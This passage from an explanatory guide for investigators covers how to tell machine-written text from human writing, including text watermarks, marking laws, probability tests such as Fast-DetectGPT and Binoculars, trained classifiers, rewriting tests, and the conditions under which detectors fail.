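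Every candidate comes from the model's own distribution, so the watermark never adds a word that the model could not have generated. The system also applies the watermark only the first time a given sequence of preceding tokens occurs and samples normally if it recurs. As a result, the probabilities are unchanged when averaged over all possible keys.

Google announced in 2024 that it was using SynthID-Text in its Gemini app. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that Google had compared user ratings of marked and unmarked answers and found no significant difference. It also discloses that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists text watermarks for 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. For six of the older ones, the mark may be unreliable if the user changes the temperature, top-*p* or top-*k* setting.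 OpenAI, which already puts SynthID watermarks in images, has said it is still working on marking text.

Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Police, regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some businesses that need to check their own Claude output can apply to use it. The clerk's company would probably have to go through the police. Whoever runs the test should download the result, because companies that have signed the EU code must supply it on request as a digitally signed file containing a hash of the text, an identifier for the detector and the time. These companies must also delete the submitted text immediately.

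### What a mark or a missing mark shows

A detected mark means that Claude probably processed the text at some point. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams could add an AI signature to their own press releases by having Claude clean up or translate them. The risk is real for translation, where Claude chooses every word, but smaller for proofreading, where a few corrected commas may give the detector too little to register. If an investigator has Claude translate a foreign-language text and then tests the translation, a detected mark would come from the translation and wouldn't show whether Claude wrote the original. The mark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or the chat, so it cannot identify the operator.

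A detector may find no watermark for many innocent reasons. The text may be too short, or someone may have paraphrased it. A human may have written it, or it may come from an open-weight model, a model that had no watermark at the time, or another company's model, whose watermark uses a different key.

It is also hard for an outsider to establish that a model has no watermark. Desyatirikov tried a published test that doesn't require the watermark key. The test asks a model thousands of times to complete a sentence with a word from a short list, and checks whether the preceding digits affect its choices. Ten versions of the test found no watermark on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic states is watermarked. Experiments on a small local model suggested one possible reason: if the watermarking system treats the user's prompt as text it has already processed, it doesn't mark the words immediately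 after a phrase copied from the prompt, which are the words the test measured.

A redesigned test found a pattern on Fable, though frequent refusals made the planned result inconclusive. A matching pattern appeared on Claude Sonnet 5 after Anthropic began listing that model as marked, so a watermark is the most likely explanation. But the test found nothing on Haiku 4.5, which was also on the list by then.

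A negative result from the provider's own detector can still be evidence that a text did not come from the provider's model, if the text is long and unedited and the model is known to watermark its output. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment, the detector missed 1.6 percent of watermarked passages. At that miss rate, a negative result would be about 60 times as likely for a text from elsewhere as for one from the watermarked model. The examiner needs a measured miss rate for the actual model before using such a ratio.

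### The laws on marking

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, so that machines can detect it. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, a deadline that has just passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

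The code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the Commission. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, which excludes many fraudulent payment requests. They must add both a watermark and signed metadata to images and most other files, but plain text has nowhere to store metadata. Bontcheva and colleagues concede that text watermarks may be less reliable, and they let companies restrict text detectors to verified experts for now.

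According to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 narrow the duty further by exempting captions and other short outputs, source code, AI translations, and editing that leaves the meaning unchanged. Anthropic marks translations anyway, so investigators need to know each company's practice as well as the law.

People who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest have a separate duty to label it. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so an unlabelled article may be machine-written and still lawful.

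An investigator who suspects that a hosted model wrote a text currently has to try each company's detector in turn. The code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require a visible notice on AI-generated text and a hidden label in file metadata. Anyone can delete the notice, and the metadata is lost when someone pastes the text elsewhere. The rules may help more by creating provider records, since a service can omit the visible notice at a user's request only if it keeps logs for at least six months.

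California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires marks in images, video and audio but does not cover text. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg nevertheless linked Anthropic's watermark to both California's and Europe's transparency rules.

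## Testing whether a machine wrote the text

An investigator who finds no watermark, prompt leak or provider record has only the wording as evidence. There are four ways to test it. A program can measure how predictable the words are to a language model, or a classifier can apply patterns learned from millions of labelled examples. The investigator can also have a chatbot rewrite the text and count the changes, or ask people who know LLM writing well to read it and judge. On unaltered text, commercial classifiers now make the fewest mistakes of the automatic methods, but their results are the hardest to explain.

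### Probability tests

Perplexity is a poor test by itself because it depends on the subject as well as the writer. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this "the capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. That pairing is very unlikely under a model that scores the answer without the request, so the text got a higher perplexity than the average human text and could pass as human. A perplexity test can also mistake human writing for a machine's, because some text, such as "4, 5, 6" after "1, 2, 3", has very low perplexity whoever writes it.

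It makes more sense to compare the surprise in a text with the surprise that one would expect at the same points. DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by altering the text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, describe the procedure:

1. A helper model makes about a hundred slightly different versions of the text, replacing roughly 15 percent of the tokens each time.
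2. A scoring model computes the log-probability of the original and of every version.
3. The program subtracts the average for the versions from the figure for the original.

In symbols, with *x* for the original and *x̃* for an altered version:

d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

A model tends to choose likely words, so most changes to its text make it less likely, and *d* is positive. People choose words for their meaning, so changes to their text can make it more or less likely, and *d* tends to be close to zero.

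The drawback is that the scoring model has to run again for each version. Fast-DetectGPT avoids this by leaving the text alone. In a single run, the scoring model already gives a probability to every token that could have stood at each position. From these the program can calculate the log-probability that a randomly drawn token would have on average, and how much it would vary. The score is:

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

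Here μ is the expected log-probability of the whole text, and σ is its standard deviation. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, human texts scored around 0 and machine texts around 3. A job that took DetectGPT about 22 hours took the new method about four minutes.

The invented phrase "Please pay the invoice today", which had a log-probability of −9, is short enough to score by hand. The calculation also requires the probabilities of the other tokens the model could have chosen. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to eight tokens at the position of "invoice", and probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to three tokens at each of the other positions. The expected log-probability at each of those other positions is ½ × (−1) + ¼ × (−2) + ¼ × (−2) = −1.5. Every possible value is 0.5 away from that average, so the variance is 0.25.

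| Token | Log-probability (base 2) | Expected | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Please | −1 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| pay | −2 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| the | −1 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| invoice | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| today | −2 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | −9 | −9 | 1 |

The score is (−9 + 9) / √1 = 0, which is typical of human writing. If the writer had picked the most likely token each time, with "settle" instead of "pay" and "now" instead of "today", and the other probabilities had stayed the same, the total would be −7 and the score 2. "Invoice" is the most surprising word in the phrase, but it doesn't affect either score because any other word there would have been just as surprising.

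A score of 2 is also the highest this phrase could reach. In a text four times as long with the same pattern, the difference in the numerator would be four times as large but σ would only double, so the score would rise to 4. Probability tests therefore work better on longer texts.

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts, and it uses two closely related models. The top of its fraction is the logarithm of the text's perplexity. The bottom is the logarithm of the *cross-perplexity*, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are, on average, to the other:

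B = log PPL / log X-PPL

A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. If two models both assigned exactly the probabilities in the table, the original phrase would score 1.8 / 1.8 = 1, and the version with the likelier words would score 1.4 / 1.8 = 0.78. Hans and colleagues set their threshold at 0.901, so only the second would count as machine-written. The capybara text scored 0.73, which correctly marks it as machine-written, whereas DetectGPT classified it as human-written.

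Both methods need the model's probabilities for words that do not appear in the text. Companies that host closed models seldom reveal all of these probabilities. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing ones, but examiners usually score a text with open-weight models instead. These substitutes can work well, since language models learn from much the same human writing. Bao and colleagues measured how well they work with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a random machine text gets a more machine-like score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For text from five open models, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUC was 0.989 when it used the model that wrote the text and 0.968 when it used substitutes.

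Those models are now very old, and the tests look much weaker on recent ones. In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried several detectors on text from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, with 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts for each kind of writing. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT caught 33 percent of the machine-written essays and 0.1 percent of the product reviews. Binoculars caught 41.9 percent of the essays and none of the scientific abstracts. In 2024, Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's output at a far stricter threshold.

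Most of these researchers work for GPTZero, which sells a competing detector, and they ran Binoculars with a pair of Llama 2 models from 2023. A newer pair might do better. Still, they offer a plausible explanation, which is that old open models no longer predict well what the latest closed models will write.

Researchers are still developing this approach. *SPADE* (2026) runs both tests with newer model pairs from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, and adds a test that compares a text's scores at high and low temperature. *FIBER* (2026) keeps the Fast-DetectGPT score as its main signal and combines it with other detectors' results. *AdaDetectGPT* learns from labelled examples how best to use the log-probabilities, and offers statistical guarantees on its error rates.

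### Trained classifiers

To train a classifier, a developer usually starts with an existing language model and feeds it texts labelled "human" or "machine". Training adjusts the model's parameters until its output matches the labels. Nobody has to specify how the two kinds of text differ or have access to the model that wrote the suspect text. But the classifier needs many examples, and as Kumarage and colleagues point out, it tends to do worse on text from models that were not represented in its training data. Its developer therefore has to keep collecting text from each new model.

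GPTZero and Pangram are two of the leading commercial classifiers. According to Adam and colleagues, GPTZero's training database holds more than 28 million documents, including 16 million news items. The company generates machine text with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Early versions of GPTZero relied on perplexity. Icard and colleagues still class it as a perplexity-based method, but the current product is a trained classifier, so results from 2023 don't apply to it.

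A classifier trained on a large collection can still learn the wrong thing. In one set of scientific papers that Adam and colleagues examined, the human texts were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the machine texts had normal capitals and spacing. A classifier could sort that set almost perfectly by spacing alone, but it would then mistake any properly typed human paper for machine text.

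A developer can train a detector on closely matched human and machine texts, with the same subject, length and layout, so that little except the writing differs. GPTZero's developers do something similar for text that an LLM has polished. They have a model improve a human document, then compare the two versions. They discard pairs that are too different, because a model could have written the second version without the first, and pairs that are too similar, because the classifier might learn to flag untouched human writing.

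Both products can also classify a text as a mixture of human and machine writing. With only two categories, a score of 50 percent could mean either that a machine wrote half the text or that the result is inconclusive. GPTZero gives separate probabilities for "human", "AI" and "mixed", and also scores each sentence.

### Rewriting tests

Anyone with a chatbot can try the method that Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RAIDAR*. The examiner pastes in the text with a request such as "Help me polish this" and measures how much the chatbot changes. The idea is that a model will leave machine-written text mostly alone, because it already resembles what the model would have written. In one example, GPT-3.5 reworded most of a customer's restaurant review, which described the service as "a little high falutin'", but made far fewer changes to a machine-written review of the same place.

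RAIDAR measures the change with the *Levenshtein distance*, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. To allow for length, it converts the distance into a similarity:

similarity = 1 − (Levenshtein distance) / (length of the longer text)

If a chatbot changes "Pls pay the invoice today" to "Please pay the invoice today", it inserts three letters. The longer version has 28 characters, including spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 3/28, or about 0.89. If the chatbot is given the second version and returns it unchanged, the similarity is 1.

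The method needs only the text the chatbot returns, so it works with closed models whose probabilities are hidden. Mao and colleagues also tried two variations. In one, the chatbot reverses the text's meaning, polishes the result and reverses it again, to see whether the original text comes back. In the other, the chatbot rewrites the text several times, to see how much the rewrites differ from one another.

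The results are reported as *F1 scores*, which combine the share of machine texts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Scores ranged from 60 percent on news to 95 percent on computer code. The results date from early 2024 and mostly concern GPT-3.5 and its predecessors.

The main difficulty is setting the threshold for how much change indicates a human author. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026), a report on a detection contest, used a version of RAIDAR as its baseline. The baseline's F1 score was 0.85 with one rule for setting the threshold and 0.53 with another. *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) found that the best threshold often differs between kinds of writing, and proposed training the rewriting model so that the method works better across them.

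The choice of rewriting model also matters. When Icard and colleagues applied RAIDAR to their French articles, five of the seven models changed the fake news less than the mainstream press, as the theory predicts. Gemma changed the fake news more, and Qwen showed no significant difference. An examiner who had used only Gemma would have reached the wrong conclusion. RAIDAR is probably more useful for comparing two large groups of similar texts than for judging a single email.

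### Human readers

Most people are bad at recognising machine text. The student volunteers who tested GLTR in 2019 did little better than chance without its coloured highlighting. People who often use LLMs for writing seem to be much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one of 300 English non-fiction articles. These users looked for words that LLMs overuse, but also considered how formal, original and clear the writing was.

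Experience reading essays professionally is not enough to identify machine-written ones reliably. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers at an American public policy programme to judge up to 100 application essays each. Half were probably human-written and half probably machine-written. The officers' AUC was 0.70, which is better than guessing but much too low to justify accusing anyone. The researchers took the "correct" answers from GPTZero, so some of the officers' apparent mistakes may have been GPTZero's.

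Unlike most detection software, a human reader can point to a phrase and explain what is odd about it. But what readers know about the case can also sway them. An investigator who wants to use readers should first test them on texts of known origin, then give them the suspect text mixed with similar ones, without telling them which is the suspect text.

### How researchers compare detectors

A developer can make almost any detector look good by choosing easy texts, so researchers have built shared tests. The largest in wide use is *RAID* (2024), which covers 11 models and eight kinds of writing, from news and recipes to poetry, with different sampling settings and 11 ways of disguising the text. *RAID* tests 12 detectors on about 6.2 million generated texts, 2,000 for each combination. This scale is useful for finding weak points, but the models are from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama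 2 or earlier, so a high score does not show that a detector can recognise current ones. The texts are also public, so developers can train detectors on them.

Contests reduce that second problem. In PAN's AI-detection task, the organisers run each team's software on texts the team has not seen. One of PAN's measures rewards a detector for leaving uncertain cases undecided, as a careful forensic examiner should. The US standards agency NIST runs an evaluation in which some teams generate text and others try to detect it.

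The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of texts. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, most of the texts in the collection of essays and scientific writing counted as AI, so a program that labelled every text "AI" would get an F1 of 0.743. Six of the ten detectors scored exactly that, with false positive rates between 98.6 and 100 percent. Their F1 alone might have made them look fairly good. Accuracy has the same weakness, since it also depends on the mix of texts in the test.

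AUC does not depend on the mix of human and machine text, but it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all human-written texts. In Adam and colleagues' tests on creative writing, Binoculars had a respectable AUC of 0.82 but caught only 22.4 percent of the machine-written stories at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

Hans and colleagues argue for fixing a low false positive rate and then reporting how much machine text the detector catches at that rate. They chose 0.01 percent, or one human text in 10,000 wrongly flagged, which was the lowest rate they could measure reliably. A detector's performance at higher false positive rates is of no use to an investigator who is about to accuse somebody.

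The acceptable false positive rate depends on the use. A platform that checks a million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them at a rate of 1 percent, and about 100 at 0.01 percent.

### Results on unaltered text

Under favourable conditions, the best commercial detectors are now very accurate. In *Synthetic Sources?*, a study of how often AI search tools cite machine-written pages, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) first tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. They took 200 human texts from RAID, split equally between research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. They then had a model write a new text from the first four words of each, using GPT-5.3 for 70 texts and Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 65 each. Both detectors classified all 400 texts correctly.

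This is an impressive result, but a detector with a small false positive rate could also make no errors on 200 human texts. The human half of the test may also have been easier than it looks, because GPTZero's developers regularly collect public datasets for training and the detector may have been trained on some of the RAID texts.

The researchers' second check went less well. They collected 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. Pangram classified 31.4 percent of the articles as human and GPTZero about 30.4 percent, and the two detectors disagreed about 19 articles. Nobody knows for certain who or what wrote them. Some may be human work that the detectors classified correctly, and others may be machine-written text that a person edited, which makes detection harder. Investigators should expect to miss more machine-written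 text in real cases than in the laboratory.

Isley and colleagues provide better evidence about false positives, because their oldest texts are almost certainly human. They ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025, most of which contained five essays of 250 to 500 words. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, GPTZero flagged virtually none. By 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56 percent of applicants. The researchers counted only high-confidence flags, so the result doesn't show how often GPTZero's less confident flags are wrong.

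They also found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than American ones. In 2023, by contrast, Liang and colleagues reported that commercial detectors had flagged 48 to 76 percent of English-test essays by non-native speakers. The new finding may not hold for all second-language writers, since applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than most.

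*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a broader study from the University of Chicago, compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality and an open-source classifier on texts of many kinds and lengths. The commercial detectors outperformed the open-source one. Pangram performed best and was the only detector to keep false positives to 0.5 percent or less without losing accuracy elsewhere.

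Whether GPTZero or Pangram ranks first depends on who runs the test and when. GPTZero has since reported its own results on what it calls the Chicago Booth benchmark, with accuracy of 99.5 percent for GPTZero, 99.1 percent for Pangram and 85 percent for Originality. In Adam and colleagues' tests on five kinds of writing, GPTZero detected between 97.4 and 99.7 percent of machine texts and Pangram between 87.2 and 99.8 percent. Both were almost perfect on essays, and Pangram was weakest on scientific abstracts. GPTZero's figures deserve some suspicion because the company tested its own product, but the independent results also put both detectors well ahead of the free ones.

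These accuracy results may not hold for the newest models, because developers have already replaced several of the models tested. An investigator can check quickly by generating a few dozen texts of the relevant kind with a current model, collecting the same number of human-written ones, and running both sets through the detector.

### Choosing a detector

The language of the text is the first thing to check, since most of the evidence concerns English. Adam and colleagues tested three commercial detectors on 1,100 human and 1,100 machine texts in 24 languages. GPTZero was 98.8 percent accurate, an older version of Pangram 97.5 percent and Originality 91.5 percent. But the sample averaged only about 46 human texts per language, far too few to establish a false positive rate for any one language. A probability test will work in another language only if the scoring models predict text in that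 language well. *VietBinoculars* (2025), for example, adapts Binoculars to Vietnamese.

A text may be too short to test. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars performed better when given more of each document, and Mao and colleagues saw broadly the same pattern with RAIDAR. The email to the accounts clerk is only a few sentences long, so a detector's score for it would mean little.

Privacy may exclude the most accurate products. To use GPTZero or Pangram, an investigator normally has to send the text to the company, which may be unacceptable for police evidence, medical letters or a client's confidential email. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars can run on the investigator's own computer with models of about seven or eight billion parameters, which a good graphics card can handle. RAIDAR can run locally too, but it is slow. Icard and colleagues needed an average of 95.5 hours of graphics-card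 time per model for about 5,000 articles, or a little over a minute for each article. (Commercial detectors can be expensive at scale: *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* left GPTZero and Pangram out of one comparison because running them on all six datasets would have cost more than $1,500.)

The investigator may also have to explain the result to a disciplinary panel or a court. Binoculars is good for this because its formula is short and its models are public, so another expert can repeat the calculation and get the same number. An examiner can also choose the threshold to suit the case, and *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) describes how users calibrate it to the false positive rate they want. The same study notes that GPTZero is a black box, which limits insight into how it works.

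GPTZero's developers have tried to make its results easier to understand with Deep Scan, a feature that highlights the sentences that most affected the score. In a test on 100 documents, removing those sentences lowered its estimate of the probability that AI wrote the text. This shows that the sentences influenced the classifier, but not that a person would have been unlikely to write them, which is what a court would want to know.

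A commercial classifier is the obvious choice for sorting a large batch of texts when confidentiality is not a concern. If someone may challenge the result, it is sensible to run an open test as well, provided the examiner has first checked that it works on similar texts from current models. An open test that fails this check adds nothing, however easy it is to explain. The examiner should record the version of every detector, the threshold, the full output and the date, because companies often update their products and the same text may get a different score a month later.

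## Checking for the conditions under which detectors fail

A detector that makes few mistakes on long English essays may do badly on a three-line email, a school report in Kazakh or a memo that a chatbot has polished. An examiner can check for most of these conditions before running any software.

| Condition | Signs to look for | Likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short text | Under about 200 words, or under the vendor's stated minimum | False flags or misses, depending on the detector |
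| Unfamiliar genre or language | The vendor does not list the language or publish error rates for this kind of writing | False flags or misses |
| Model newer than the detector | The text is more recent than the version of the detector | Misses |
| Mixed authorship | Drafts exist, the style changes partway through, or the writer mentions using an assistant | Depends on what counts as machine text |
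| Paraphrase | Another text makes the same points in the same order in different words | Some misses |
| Commercial rewriting tool | Quotations, names or figures differ from those in the sources | Many misses |

### Short texts

A detector's score is usually an average over tokens, and an average over a few tokens varies more than one over many. A threshold that suits long texts can therefore be wrong for short ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive a formula for the false positive rate when the average score of human text is the same at every length:

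false positive rate = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

Here *n* is the length of the text, *n₀* is the length for which the examiner set the threshold, and *z* is how far the threshold lies above the human average at *n₀*, in standard deviations. Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point. If the false positive rate at *n₀* is 1 percent, *z* is about 2.33. In a text a quarter as long, the threshold is about 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12.2 percent of human texts exceed it.

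Binoculars behaved similarly in their experiments. With a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of 200-token human texts, it flagged 16.7 percent of 50-token texts and 29.4 percent of 10-token texts. A plain log-likelihood test erred in the other direction, flagging only 1 percent of 10-token human texts. The scoring model assigns lower average probabilities to the tokens in short passages, probably because it has less context to predict from.

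Setting a separate threshold for each text length corrects the false positive rate, but short texts still contain too little evidence for reliable detection. With these thresholds, Binoculars caught 59.1 percent of machine texts at 200 tokens, 21.6 percent at 50 and 10.5 percent at 10, while flagging about 5 percent of human texts. Janga and Zhan propose that software should report "insufficient evidence at this length" when it would catch too few machine texts. They generated the machine texts with two fairly small models, so the exact figures may not apply to other models.

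Detectors fail in different ways on short texts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), cutting texts to 50 words reduced Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate from 72 to 32 percent, while false positives stayed at 1 percent. The apparent improvement of RADAR, a trained classifier, on short texts came with false positives on 61 percent of the human ones. Binoculars was stable, which conflicts with Janga and Zhan's results. This disagreement is a good reason to test a detector at the length of the questioned text.

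Training on short texts can help. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) trained a separate detector for each text length, using scientific writing. The detectors' AUC was 0.84 to 0.87 at 25 characters and above 0.99 at 200. However, the training and test texts came from the same collection, so the detectors are unlikely to do as well on an email from an unknown sender.

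### Unfamiliar genres and languages

Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested detectors on Kazakh, which GPTZero and Pangram do not list among their supported languages. The human texts were 3,811 passages published before ChatGPT. Of five free detectors trained on English, the worst flagged 81.4 percent of the human passages in the test set, and another flagged no passages, human or machine. After Ozaman reset their thresholds to flag about 1 percent of human passages, none caught more than 1.3 percent of the machine text.

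Binoculars did better, but only with some scoring models. It detected 50.3 percent of the machine text with a pair of Gemma 4 models and did no better than guessing with a pair of Qwen3 models.

A detector that Ozaman built with Kazakh data wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of human passages. It caught 85.2 percent of text from models whose text it had trained on, but only 61.3 percent from two models developed for Kazakh. These figures probably overstate its accuracy slightly, because Ozaman chose the final settings after seeing the test results. Still, they show that training on local data can recover much of the lost accuracy. Such training can also introduce new errors. Another of Ozaman's classifiers wrongly flagged 7.6 percent of full-length human passages and 24.4 percent of those cut to 50 words, partly because the machine texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones.

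False positive rates also vary by genre within English. When Janga and Zhan applied one log-likelihood threshold to all their 50-token texts, it flagged 13.2 percent of human-written passages from Wikipedia and 0.8 percent of those from news articles. A detector with a low average false positive rate can therefore have a high one for the kind of text in question.

Differences between genres in recent writing are harder to interpret. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 26.6 percent of theology abstracts and 2.1 percent of chemistry abstracts, while GPTZero flagged 15.2 and 1.1 percent. The researchers suggest that the detectors react to long words and academic vocabulary. But neither detector flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, 74 of them in theology,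 so greater use of AI among theologians is at least as good an explanation.

### Models newer than the detector

The most detailed evidence on new models comes from Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each of 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They then trained detectors on the rewrites, with thresholds set to flag 1 percent of human abstracts.

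Detectors trained on a model's own rewrites caught nearly all of them. When trained only on earlier models from the same company, detectors still caught at least 85 percent of the rewrites from 18 of 20 models, but only 26.6 percent of those from GPT-5 and 3.8 percent of those from Meta's Muse-Glimmer. A detector may therefore work well for several releases and then fail on the next.

Detectors trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 also failed on an older model, catching at most 0.2 percent of GPT-4's rewrites, so the latest detector is not necessarily the best one for an examiner with a text from 2023. The most useful warning sign was a difference in how often two models used each word. The larger the difference, the worse a detector trained on one model did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85.

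Using several detectors at once can increase false positives. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors and counted an abstract as machine-written if any one of them flagged it, they wrongly flagged 11.9 percent of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all the models' rewrites kept false positives at 0.8 percent but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. An examiner who tries one product after another until one flags the text increases the risk of a false positive in the same way as running all 23 detectors.

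They also tested a commercial product, Pangram 3.3.2. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it missed 6.5 percent of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram retired that version in September 2026, so these figures don't describe the current one, but they show that a detector's flag can be strong evidence even when the absence of a flag means little.

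A frontier chatbot may now give a reasonable second opinion. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), published on December 1, researchers simply asked models who had written each text. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of fully machine-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones, about as good as Pangram 4.1. On stories newer than the models' training data, accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percent. The documents averaged 751 words, so the result is weak evidence about short messages. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

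### When a model has polished a person's writing

Most tests compare text that a person wrote with text that a model wrote from scratch. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, added the cases in between. They started with 1,800 human texts: news articles, stories and web pages. Four open models each wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote that text, and separately rewrote the human original. These are the shares that two probability tests caught at a false positive rate of 1 percent:

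| How the text was produced | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model wrote it | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| A model wrote it, then rewrote it | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| A person wrote it, then a model rewrote it | 30.8% | 15.1% |

A second pass through a model therefore does not explain the low figures in the last row. The human origin of the text seems to matter, but the comparison is imperfect because the models changed the human texts more heavily than their own. The four models were also small, with three to nine billion parameters.

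Results for trained classifiers vary widely. In Perrone and Romano's test, RADAR detected only 12.2 percent of the rewritten human texts. In a different test, Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of two commercial classifiers, Pangram flagged 64.4 percent of the results and GPTZero flagged 37.6 percent. Six frontier models tested by Desai and colleagues attributed the wording of 77 to 81 percent of such texts to AI.

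These flags are not obviously mistakes. Perrone and Romano's benchmark counts a flag on a rewritten human text as a success, while Karr and colleagues also treat it as a possible false accusation. Desai and colleagues found that they could not fairly score Pangram on polished text, because their benchmarks count any text that has passed through an LLM as AI prose, while Pangram labels a text "AI-assisted" only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. In one of these benchmarks, the lightest edits changed a median of only 2 percent of the words.

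*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* shows how much a detector's score depends on the policy it is tested against. Its researchers logged each edit and each request to a model, so they could score the same texts under different policies. When the policy counted every sentence written mostly by AI as a violation, GPTZero had an F1 of 0.87 and Pangram 0.85. When the policy allowed sentences that resulted from a request to polish the language, their scores fell to 0.26 and 0.25, and they flagged more than half of the acceptable sentences. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because fewer sentences broke the second policy. But the detectors also could not distinguish polished sentences from prohibited ones, because their input did not include the request that produced each sentence.

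When a person has used a model to polish a text, a detector's flag correctly indicates that the model chose much of the wording. It would be wrong to take the flag as evidence that the person didn't do their own thinking, or that a finance director didn't send an email that bears their name. The examiner should establish what the client wants to know before running the test, and should ask for drafts if the answer depends on what the person and the model each contributed.

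### Paraphrase and commercial rewriting tools

Perrone and Romano's results suggest that an ordinary paraphrase by the model that wrote the text does limited harm to detection. It lowered the scores of the two probability tests by 10 to 13 percentage points.

Commercial tools that promise to make machine text pass as human can sharply reduce detection rates. After Karr and colleagues ran their machine-written and machine-polished abstracts through one of these tools, Pangram and GPTZero flagged about 4 percent or fewer. The two detectors also agreed less with each other. On the recent abstracts, the rank correlation between their scores fell from 0.74 to 0.19, where 1 would mean they ranked the texts in the same order.

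Most of the rewritten texts scored well below both detectors' thresholds. That left little difference between scores to rank, so the low correlation doesn't mean that the detectors usually classify the same text differently. An examiner who runs both products on such a text will usually get two "human" results, and the second adds very little to the first.

Humanizing tools vary in how well they evade detectors. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested 11 of these tools against seven commercial detectors. The average probability the detectors assigned to human authorship ranged from 0.13 to 0.96, depending on the tool.

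These tools may leave other evidence. Each tool changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35 to 65 percent of the documents that contained any. Quotations changed most often, and no tool kept more than 4 of 15 word for word. An examiner can check a suspect article's quotations and figures against the original sources in minutes, without a detector. Mismatches are suggestive at best, because careless journalists also misquote people, models invent quotations without these tools, and Wang and colleagues had only 20 suitable documents for each tool.

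Some signal can also survive in the wording. Wang and colleagues asked Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options, whether a human or an AI had produced each text. It separated US government prose from machine-rewritten versions with an AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for four other detectors. But at a threshold of 0.5 it labeled 24 percent of the human originals as AI, an error rate too high to justify using it at that setting to accuse a writer.

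### Non-native writers

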